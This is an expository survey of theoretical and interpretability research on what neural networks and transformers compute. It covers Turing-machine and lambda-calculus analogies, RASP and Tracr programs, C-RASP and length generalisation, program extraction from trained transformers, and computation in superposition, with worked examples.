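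*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes software that turns a Turing machine's rules into network weights without training. The software includes two versions of Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. The version with four layers per machine step uses base 4 and single precision, and Bates describes it as stable for typical inputs. The version with one layer per step uses base 40, so each pop from a stack multiplies the error by 40. Bates calculates that even a 53-bit significand allows only nine reliable pops, enough to check whether a string of eight parentheses is balanced. Bates reports that this version degrades after about eight.

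This fragility is a reason to doubt that trained networks use anything like this encoding. Trained networks still work well after rounding to eight bits, and eight bits would hold only four stack symbols. A network with any fixed precision has finitely many states, so it is strictly a finite-state machine, like the two-state parity machine but much larger. A laptop also has finitely many states, but its owner can add memory without disturbing what is already there. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that networks with arbitrary real-valued weights can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because an infinitely precise weight can hold an infinite table of answers, much as a non-uniform circuit family can.

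The library's other construction, a transformer based on a 2021 proof by Wei, Chen and Ma, avoids the problem because it works on values of 0 and 1, for which single-precision arithmetic is exact. At each step it adds a vector that records the machine's state, the head's position and the symbol just written, but it never stores the current tape. To read a square, it uses attention to search these records for the last step that wrote there. If there was none, it reads the original input. For a parenthesis checker with six states, five symbols and at most 100 steps, each vector has 59 numbers, and seven attention layers find the step number one bit at a time. Memory grows by adding vectors, as it does when a language model's text gets longer.

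### What the theorems establish

All these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Bournez and colleagues prove that a single narrow ReLU network, applied repeatedly to its own output, can approximate any computable function if its input includes a description of that function. They don't claim to offer practical tools for training. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, turn circuits into networks gate by gate, as Poggio does. For a Turing machine that stops within a set time, the size of their network grows roughly as the square of that time. They conclude that neural networks can perform any reasoning task, but they assume the networks are "perfectly trained", which leaves out whether training finds the right weights, the question that matters most for real networks.

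However, the evidence on training suggests that networks do not learn a machine's rules, at least for short computations. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to simulate automata, and the transformers learned shortcuts that did poorly on unseen lengths. A network that had learned the automaton's rules would have continued to work at those lengths. Bates leaves open whether a network that starts as an exact simulator would keep its solution under further training or drift towards such shortcuts.

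Bates also argues that the readability of these hand-built networks would not carry over to trained ones, because training may reorder, rescale and entangle the neurons. Entanglement is the main difficulty. A layer of H neurons has H! possible orderings, but reordering alone doesn't change which neurons are connected, so a researcher can still trace the connections.

### A fixed number of steps per token

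A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers however hard the question is, whereas a Turing machine can take ten steps on one input and a million on another of the same length. If a model has to answer immediately, its depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Parallel shortcuts, such as the running sums for parity, help with some long computations, but theorists know of none for many others.

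Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, relaxes this limit. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. The text also serves as memory. As Bates recounts, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers writing a polynomial number of intermediate tokens have the power of polynomial-time Turing machines. In 2025 Li and Wang proved that even a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine, given a long enough context window.

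The two constructions need different resources to simulate, for example, a machine that runs for 1,000 steps and uses 50 squares of tape. Ignoring constant factors, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction writes one token per step, but its context must hold the input and all 1,000 tokens, and its numbers need slightly more precision as the run gets longer. Li and Wang's construction needs a window of only about 50 tokens and no extra precision, but it writes about 50 tokens per step, or 50,000 in total. The networks in both constructions have chosen weights, so the theorems show that written steps can serve as a tape but leave open whether a particular trained model uses its text this way.

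### Exact procedures and networks that are usually right

Another, broader objection to using Turing machines here is that the classical theory was developed for fixed programs that solve a well-defined problem and can be proved correct for every input. A trained network is a huge, automatically generated procedure that usually works but comes with no guarantee. A language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so pretraining has produced a learning procedure that nobody wrote.

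The classical picture of computation can mislead by suggesting that a machine must work in isolation, using only axioms fixed in advance. Roger Penrose, among others, relied on this assumption when he argued from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that mathematicians must do something that computers cannot. The theorem implies that no program can list a consistent set of axioms from which every truth of arithmetic follows. But a machine that takes in evidence from outside can adopt new axioms, and like a mathematician it can sometimes be wrong.

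One defense of the classical theory is that it never really separated programs from data. A universal Turing machine reads its program from the tape, and in the lambda calculus programs and data are both terms, so a large input that changes how the machine behaves is nothing new. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the point about guarantees. Although a Turing machine can run a learning procedure that sometimes fails, most classical theorems are not about such procedures.

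A better reply is that we should ask what machines can do with realistic limits on time and memory, rather than with unlimited resources. The theory then becomes informative again, and the chain-of-thought theorems are good examples. However, complexity theory usually considers the worst case, while practice depends on typical cases. For example, the simplex method for optimisation is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on most real ones.

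Other researchers want to keep Turing machines but make them smooth. If a machine's program assigns a probability to each possible instruction, programs vary continuously, and researchers can study them with the same calculus that describes training. In their view, the classical theory failed because it was too discrete and too pessimistic, and a smooth version that accounts for how training favours simple solutions could still explain networks. This approach would at least address how training finds programs, which the existence theorems do not. The technical work is incomplete, and it would still take experiments to show that a given network resembles any of these programs.

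### Substitution and names

The lambda calculus suggests different things to look for in a network. Its one rule, beta-reduction, replaces every occurrence of a function's variable with a copy of the whole argument, whatever its size, so (λx.xx)M becomes MM.

Substitution has to respect variable binding. In λx.M, the λ binds x, making it a placeholder within M whose name is arbitrary, so λx.x and λy.y are the same function. Applying λx.λy.x to a variable y from outside should give a function that ignores its input and returns the outer y. Replacing x with y directly gives λy.y, which returns its input instead. Renaming the inner variable to z first gives the correct answer, λz.y.

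A single pass through a transformer has no obvious counterpart to substitution. The vector at each position has a fixed width, so an attention head can add a vector that stands for an expression but can't insert an arbitrarily large expression into another one. Text can grow, however, and transformers can learn to perform substitution on text. *Towards a Neural Lambda Calculus* (2023) trained a transformer to read a lambda term and write its reduced form. Accuracy reached 99.73% for single steps and 97.70% for full reductions, but these figures don't show how the transformer produces its answers.

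*Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) builds beta-reduction, the lambda calculus's rewriting rule, out of model neurons that communicate in pulses. One reason for using the lambda calculus is that each rewriting step is local, which should suit local neural circuits. Like work on networks that simulate Turing machines, the paper shows that networks can implement the formalism.

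### Looking up variables

Practical interpreters often keep a table of names and values and look up each variable when they evaluate it, instead of using substitution. Attention is well suited to this lookup, and there is much better evidence for lookup than for substitution in trained networks.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q among unrelated assignments, and the network had to give the value of z. At first the network guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56%. Eventually it learned to follow chains of up to four assignments, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9%.

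Patching showed the value moving along the chain from one assignment to the next in successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network partly reused a general operation. Wu and colleagues also found separate groups of directions in the residual stream for names and values, which is close to how a variable works. Swapping only the value directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions had it 87% of the time. But the network kept its early shortcut for answers on the first line, and in the longest chains the patching signal disappeared partway, so the experiments don't fully explain how it handles them. Following a chain one assignment at a time also uses up layers, so this method can't handle arbitrarily long chains.

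Whether a network learns variables seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, made from arbitrary tokens. They estimated an average activation for each role, A and B, and swapped one for the other to see whether the network would switch to the other pattern. With 100 tokens and two rules, it switched 5% of the time. With ten rules, it switched 95% of the time, although both networks had reached 95% accuracy before they were measured. Ordinary MLPs developed the same role representations as transformers when the data were varied enough, which suggests that attention isn't essential for variables, though it may make lookup easy.

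Language models trained on ordinary text also bind things together, but less cleanly. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on questions like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They found three ways of retrieving "Ann":

- The positional mechanism notes that "pie" is in the second clause and fetches the name from the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the name bound to "pie".
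- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "Ann" itself, which an earlier part of the model has already retrieved. The model needs this because attention only looks backwards, so the vector for "Ann" can't contain information about "pie", which comes later.

In lists of 20 clauses that each bound three things together, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle, where its signal spread to neighbouring clauses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in a small Gemma model. A combination of all three mechanisms matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. A variable in the lambda calculus works equally well wherever it appears and however many others there are, whereas these models use something more like a noisy index, with the other two mechanisms as backups.

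The models seem to keep their original index when a binding changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models a text in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap the boxes' contents. Patching suggested that the models apply the swap only when asked about a box. When asked about Box R, they then fetch "sock" from its original place in the text. In one Gemma model, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Delaying the swap resembles lazy evaluation in functional programming, where a program evaluates an expression only when it needs the value.

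At least some wrong answers occur because the model holds a binding but fails to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of nouns and actions, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one noun. When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier trained on its activations still picked the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. Pushing the activations towards the classifier's answer improved accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average.

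### Functions as arguments

In functional programming, "filter" takes a list and a test, such as "is this a fruit?", and returns the items that pass. The test is itself a function, so filter is a simple case of passing a function as an argument. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, looked for an equivalent in Llama-70B. They recorded the query vectors of a few attention heads as the model processed a prompt to find the fruit in one list, then inserted them as it processed a prompt to find the vehicle in another. The model then usually returned the fruit from the second list. This worked in 86% of cases for types of object and, with the same heads, in 84% for professions. The vectors also worked across languages and list formats.

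The heads had almost no effect (about 4%) when the test was whether one word rhymed with another. They also worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that case, the model relied more on checking each item as it read it and storing the result with the item, which Sen Sharma and colleagues compare to eager evaluation.

A query vector is a limited kind of function. Attention compares it with each item's key by an inner product, so the query can select only for properties that earlier layers have written into the keys. That would explain why it works for fruit and professions but not for rhymes. In the lambda calculus, by contrast, an argument can be any function, including one that takes functions as arguments.

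## Programming languages and logics fitted to the transformer

Neither Turing machines nor the lambda calculus naturally describes a single pass through a transformer. Another approach is to build a language from the operations a transformer performs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced one such language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They observed that recurrent networks already had a natural abstract model, the finite-state machine, but transformers had none.

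### Writing a program in RASP

Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with one row and one column per position. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, which count from 0. It has three basic operations:

- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values at that position, as an MLP does.
- Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test such as "equal" or "less than". It fills in the table with "true" wherever a key and a query pass the test. The table plays the role of an attention pattern.
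- Aggregate takes a table and a sequence of values. Each position receives the average of the values that its row selects, as in an attention head.

The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program to reverse a word looks like this:

```
first  = 1 if position is 0, otherwise 0
length = 1 / aggregate(select everything, first)
source = length - position - 1
flip   = select(keys: position, queries: source, test: equal)
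output = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Here are its values on the input "hey":

| | h | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average of first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| length | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| source | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| output | y | e | h |

Attention averages values rather than adding them, so the program finds the length by putting a 1 at one position and 0 at all the others, averaging over the whole input, and inverting the result. Each aggregate needs an attention head, and the second aggregate depends on the first, so the program needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of this size to reverse sequences, and the average accuracy was 99.9%. With one layer, accuracy fell to 23%, and doubling the heads in that layer raised it only to 41%. The program's size therefore matched the network size needed for reversal. It didn't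 match for sorting, where the program needs two layers but transformers with one layer reached 99%. The alphabet was small, and the network seems to have counted each symbol and worked out the sorted list from the counts.

Predicting the size of a network is easier than predicting its mechanism. In the reversing transformer, the second layer's attention matched the table called flip, but the first layer's head favoured the last position instead of attending evenly to all of them, so it didn't compute the length as the program does. The learned attention fully matched the program on only one of eight tasks, which was counting how often each token occurs in inputs that begin with a special marker. On three harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, and the transformers then learned those patterns and solved the tasks with over 99%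 accuracy, so transformers can clearly run these programs even though ordinary training often produces a different mechanism.

### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x", an MLP outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages these numbers over the current and earlier positions to give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

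The compiler builds a graph of the program's operations, determines which values each operation can produce, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each result. It converts elementwise operations into MLPs, many of which are lookup tables, and each pair of select and aggregate into an attention head. It then puts every component in a layer after the components it depends on and assembles the weight matrices.

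Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Tracr therefore multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes the weight on unselected tokens negligible. If a position selects no tokens, its attention weights must still sum to one, so the head attends to a marker at the start of the text.

RASP is also more permissive than the transformer architecture. A RASP program can combine two tables with "and" or "or". A head can implement "and" by adding the two sets of scores, which gives 2 to tokens that pass both tests and at most 1 to the rest. After the multiplication by 100, the tokens with a score of 2 get almost all the weight. For "or", tokens that pass one test should get as much weight as tokens that pass both, and Lindner and colleagues prove that a single head can't do this in general. Tracr accepts only programs that avoid such combinations.

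Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. The program that counts "x" uses 14 dimensions, 12 of them just to represent the input. Each variable keeps its own dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer uses it. Trained networks usually pack features into overlapping directions, attend to tokens to varying degrees, and output probabilities. Sun and Toneva add that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need.

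Lindner and colleagues tested how much of this structure survives training. They trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. The program that counts "x" worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also had nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, although the training penalised any mismatch. The compiled program had one dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number.

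Methods developed only on compiled models may not work on trained ones. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a network to read the weights Tracr produces and write out the original program. The network reproduced over 30% of programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it wrote behaved identically to the originals. But it learned from weights in a simple, regular format that training doesn't produce.

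### Threshold circuits and the effect of rounding

Theorists use programs to show what transformers can do and compare transformers with circuits to show what they can't. The most important circuit class is TC⁰, which contains the functions that circuit families can compute with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates can read any number of inputs and include AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that one pass through a transformer of fixed depth is in TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n.

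Attention computes weighted averages, which requires adding up long lists of numbers. Majority gates can do this in a fixed number of layers because they can be used to count. A transformer with a fixed number of attention layers can therefore be written as a circuit of fixed depth. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that such a transformer probably can't decide directly whether two points in a graph are connected. This conclusion depends on a standard but unproved assumption about TC⁰.

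Transformers can compute less if each number has a fixed number of bits. To attend evenly to 1,000 tokens, a head must give each one a weight of 0.001, which rounds to zero if the head stores only eight binary places. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that such transformers fall into AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰ that lacks majority gates and can't compute parity at every input length. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers given enough blank filler tokens compute exactly AC⁰ with constant precision and exactly TC⁰ with logarithmic precision.

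The type of attention also affects which languages a transformer can recognise. If each head must pick a single position, as in some idealised models, transformers recognise only star-free languages, a subset of the languages that finite-state machines recognise. This subset excludes languages that require counting in cycles, such as parity. If ties between positions always go to the leftmost one, transformers recognise even fewer languages.

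TC⁰ is too broad to predict what transformers learn. It contains parity, for instance, which they learn badly.

### A language for counting

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is a more modest candidate. It drops RASP's general select operation and keeps counting. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) defines the central operation as the number of positions up to the current one where some condition holds. A program can also compare counts and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. Balanced brackets are a standard example. The program below rejects "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order:

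| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of "yes" so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

It accepts a string if, at the last position, the first two rows are equal and the bottom row is 0. The same four lines work for strings of any length.

C-RASP can't express parity or the flip-flop task, which is to recall the most recently stored bit after a stretch of irrelevant text. Some transformers with fixed precision are provably equivalent to C-RASP and others are provably weaker, depending on where they round. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove that a version of RASP with softmax attention has exactly the power of C-RASP if it rounds down only after computing each average.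 The result assumes no position information and some conditions on the weights.

Suppose a text has 499 a's and 501 b's, and a head averages +1 for each a and −1 for each b. The exact average is −0.002. Rounding it down to eight binary places gives −1/256, which is still negative, so the network can detect that there are more b's. If the head had rounded its thousand attention weights first, they would all have become zero, and so would the average, regardless of which letter was more common.

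The distinction between C-RASP and its weaker fragment matters less for a fixed context window. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes an efficient way to translate any C-RASP program into the fragment, provided that the inputs stay below a chosen length. Below that length, the two logics differ only in program size, though the translated program may be much larger.

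### Which tasks transformers learn at every length

A language that fits transformers should help predict what training finds. The usual test is length generalisation, in which researchers train a network on short inputs and check whether it still works on longer ones. This distinguishes a program that works at every length from a lookup table, which would fail on the longer inputs.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task. RASP-L forbids most arithmetic on positions because position vectors that support it on 20 tokens may not support it on 50. A program can compare positions or move to the next one, but it cannot compute "length − position − 1". The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that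 no shorter, incorrect program fits it.

Zhou and colleagues wrote short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, copying a list without repeats, and sorting. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four. Those trained on counting sequences of up to 60 tokens were nearly perfect at 150. Zhou and colleagues found no simple program for addition, parity or copying a list with repeats, and transformers did not generalise on any of the three. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

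Seven tasks is a small sample, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. The interventions are stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues reformatted addition so that a letter marked the place of each digit and the answer began with the units, which allows a much simpler program. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. Networks began to generalise on parity when they wrote out the running parity as they went. Writing out intermediate steps made performance worse on the most-frequent-symbol task, where those steps were harder to program than the answer.

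C-RASP made it possible to prove that a task has no program, instead of inferring this from a programmer's failure to find one. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) recounts a 2025 theorem by a group including Xinting Huang: if a task has a program in C-RASP with some extra operations on positions, transformers will generalise to longer inputs. The theorem assumes an idealised form of training in which, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, a procedure selects a solution from a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary gradient descent behaves similarly.

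The largest such experiment is in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026). Yang, Veseli and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express the language of a given finite-state machine. They then trained small transformers on 125 finite-state languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The networks had no position vectors and had to track the machine's state after every symbol. Separators between symbols prevented them from reading the state directly off the latest symbol. For languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. For the others, it collapsed soon after 50 symbols, and ten times as much training data didn't help.

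C-RASP can express the language of strings made from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not the similar language made from "ab" and "aabb", and transformers generalise only on the first. Let the balance be the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the first language, the balance is −1 after both "b" and "bba", but these states can be distinguished by comparing how many b's have brought the balance to −1 with how many have brought it to −2. The first count is one higher after "b", and the counts are equal after "bba". In the second language, the balance is +1 after both "a" and "aab", and the corresponding comparison doesn't identify the state because it depends on how many "ab" blocks came earlier.

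For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network design that did best on long inputs and tried up to 1,000 random starting points. The successes therefore show that training can find a general solution, but not that it usually does. The failures are stronger evidence, since even this search didn't find a network that generalised.

Yang and colleagues' results conflict with a 2025 study of fixed-precision transformers by Li and Cotterell. That study's theory predicts success on a smaller set of languages, and its experiments agreed. Yang and colleagues point out that those experiments included only three languages that are in C-RASP but outside the smaller set. The earlier study also trained networks to classify whole strings as valid or invalid, which may be harder to learn. The broader test favours C-RASP, but whether its prediction holds may depend on how researchers pose the task.

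### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Zhou and colleagues said that their conjecture concerns behaviour, not mechanism. A network could generalise in exactly the cases where a short program exists, yet not run that program. Huang and colleagues tested whether networks run such programs by trying to recover programs from the weights of small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

They first rewrite the network as a program in their softmax version of RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the residual stream. Where possible, the variables refer to tokens and positions instead of arbitrary directions in the network. This preserves the network's behaviour, except that it replaces layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its own spread, with a fixed linear map. The resulting program is enormous, so they prune every line they can remove without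 changing the output much, and try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations such as "equal" or "previous position". They count the extraction as a success if the program matches the network's predictions, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs. These inputs have up to 150 tokens, compared with up to 50 in training.

| | Tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
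| Algorithmic tasks, network generalises | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, network fails to generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network generalises | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network fails to generalise | 3 | 0 |

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a four-layer network became a 16,201,616-line program and a one-layer network a 56-line program. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which average the tokens into a histogram and output the largest entry.

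The program for copying a list with no repeated tokens uses two attention steps. The first stores the preceding token at each position. If the network has just written 23, the second step finds the position whose stored token is 23 and copies the token there. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and called it an induction head. To copy a list backwards, the extracted program finds 23 in the list and copies the token before it. Unlike the RASP program for "hey", it never calculates the length, so it avoids the arithmetic that RASP-L forbids.

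One line of such a program also replaces many connections in a circuit diagram, because the diagram would have to link the output to every position where the relevant token might occur.

Pruning can produce a mechanism that the original network doesn't use, as Drori's pronoun experiment showed. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting the pruned program to the network's own output probabilities, including its mistakes, on varied inputs much longer than those in training. This is stronger evidence than a match on a narrow task, though a program can still disagree with the network on up to a tenth of inputs.

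Whether a network generalises is closely, but not perfectly, linked to whether a program can be extracted from it. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups did not fully overlap. On one copying task, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs, while on a task with three interleaved sequences, two yielded programs but none generalised.

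Some failures may come from the method. Five of the formal-language networks generalised but stopped working when a linear map replaced layer normalisation, so they may use short programs that it can't recover. Other networks seem to have no short program. Six were almost perfect on the training lengths and poor beyond them. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the training lengths, three of these six passed the linear-map step and three still failed.

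### Where the fit fails

In the original RASP, attention either selects a position or does not. To handle two kinds of nested brackets, Weiss and colleagues already had to add an operation that selects the best match. The extracted sorting program shows why binary selection is not enough, because its attention scores are graded. They are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and fall off gradually, which favours the next number in order. Two of the programs for nested brackets give opening and closing brackets different weights, which makes them more complicated than the counting program that a third network learned. Softmax versions of RASP can describe these networks, but they lose some of the simplicity that made the language attractive.

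MLPs are a bigger gap. An elementwise operation in RASP can be any function, so a one-line program may hide most of the computation inside that operation. Huang and colleagues could often replace MLPs with simple operations or inspect their inputs and outputs, because the variables referred to tokens and positions. If an MLP's output passes through attention into another MLP, their method may leave variables that don't refer to tokens or positions. It could also fail to capture how a network computes with continuous quantities, such as when it adds numbers by rotating angles.

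Nobody has yet extracted a program of this kind from a large language model. Huang and colleagues think a short RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that the model may contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this. The unreliable positional lookup that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found is a reason for caution, because a RASP program that selects by equality works equally well anywhere in a list.

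## Sparse circuits computed in superposition

A network in superposition uses more features than it has neurons, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. This is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network has one neuron per feature and few connections, and the weights we can inspect are a compressed version of it. If this is right, a neuron with thousands of inputs is many small gates superimposed, and dense networks do contain the few-input circuits that are so hard to find in them.

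### Storing more features than dimensions

To read a feature, a network takes the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. The reading is exact if all the directions are perpendicular. But a space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, so if there are more than d features, some of their directions will not be perpendicular to each other.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are active, 72° apart, the readout of feature 1 is 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable. The errors are worse if features 1 and 3 are active, 144° apart. The readout of each is then 1 + cos 144° = 0.19, while the readout of feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them, is 2 cos 72° = 0.62. Five features in a plane can therefore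 be read reliably only when one is active at a time.

Adding dimensions greatly reduces the interference between features. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about ±1/√d, which is ±0.03 for d = 1,000. If 10 of 10,000 features are active, their disturbances partly cancel, and the typical error in a reading is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. With 250 active features it would be 0.5, half the size of the signal. The error depends mainly on how many features are active, not on how many exist. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the useful regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. Ten active features out of 10,000 can form about 10³³ patterns.

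A network can store a very large number of features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. The hypothesis also requires the network to compute with these features by applying gates to them.

### The ANDs of all pairs

A network computes in superposition if it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that does this for the AND of every pair of m features, each of which is on or off. The obvious method instead uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x + y − 1), which outputs 1 only if both features are on. For m = 10,000, this takes 49,995,000 neurons.

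In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. The readout for the AND of two features averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, and each reads each of the 10,000 features with probability 0.1. A neuron then reads about 1,000 features, and two features share about 10 neurons. If features A, B and C are active and D and E are not, the average read-outs are:

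| Pair | Correct AND | Read-out |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both active | 1 | 1.1 |
| A and D, one active | 0 | 0.2 |
| D and E, neither active | 0 | 0.03 |

All ten neurons that read both A and B output at least 1, and about one of them also reads C and outputs 2. The neurons that read A and D receive 1 from A, which the bias cancels, so they output 0 unless they also read B or C. These counts are averages. About 2,000 of the 50 million pairs would share no neuron, so their AND could not be read out. Hänni and colleagues avoid this by connecting features to more neurons as m grows.

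In this example every feature has its own input wire. Inside a network the features would already be in superposition, and every reading would carry an error of about 1/√d. This is where the width m^(2/3) comes from. For two features to share a neuron, each must connect to at least about √d of the d neurons. With m features, each neuron then reads about m/√d of them. The errors have random signs, so they add up to roughly

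√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4).

This is small only if d is well above m^(2/3), which for 10,000 features is 464.

The result holds up to logarithmic factors, which are large here. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to (log m)²/√d. For m = 10,000, with natural logarithms, this is 85/√d, which is a valid probability only if the network has at least about 7,200 neurons. So the theorem describes how the width grows with m, but doesn't show that a network with 464 neurons would work.

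They also prove that fewer neurons are enough for a single layer. One theorem uses √m neurons, and layers with random weights can use even fewer. For any two features, some weighted sum of a random layer's neurons gives their AND, even though nobody designed the layer to compute it. So being able to read a combination of features from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

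### Removing the noise

In a deep network, errors from one layer of gates would enter the next and grow, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. They assign each feature to a random group of about √d neurons in this layer, with a random sign for each neuron. Each neuron adds up the signed readings of its features. Since few features are active, the correct total is nearly always 0, 1 or −1, and a staircase-shaped function made of several ReLUs rounds the noisy total to the nearest whole number. If the noise is below 1/3, rounding removes it. The overlap between groups adds some new interference, but it is small and doesn't build up.

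With m features, the noise reaching each neuron is again about √m / d^(3/4), so a network of width d can carry about d^1.5 features from layer to layer, or about 31,600 when d = 1,000. By alternating AND layers with correcting layers, the network can emulate a Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5 and any depth polynomial in that width, provided only a few of the circuit's values are 1 at any stage.

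Constants matter here too. For 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives a typical noise of 0.56, which is too much for the rounding step. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 neurons, one per feature, so superposition saves no neurons. Even then, the noise would exceed 1/3 on about one neuron in a thousand. With the same typical noise, a million neurons could represent 10 million features. Smaller groups would reduce the noise, but each feature would then have fewer neurons to average over.

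### How many gates can fit

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024; ICLR 2026). Given an ordered list of m′ pairs chosen from m features, the network must compute the AND of each listed pair and no others. The same architecture must be able to handle any other list with different weights.

The proof counts the possible lists of 10,000 pairs drawn from 10,000 features, of which there are about (5 × 10⁷)^10,000. Each list needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least about 256,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is 32,000 weights, which fill a square matrix about 180 neurons wide. In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, even if the network may err on some inputs. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network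 therefore needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that needs about √m′ log m′ neurons, which is close to the minimum.

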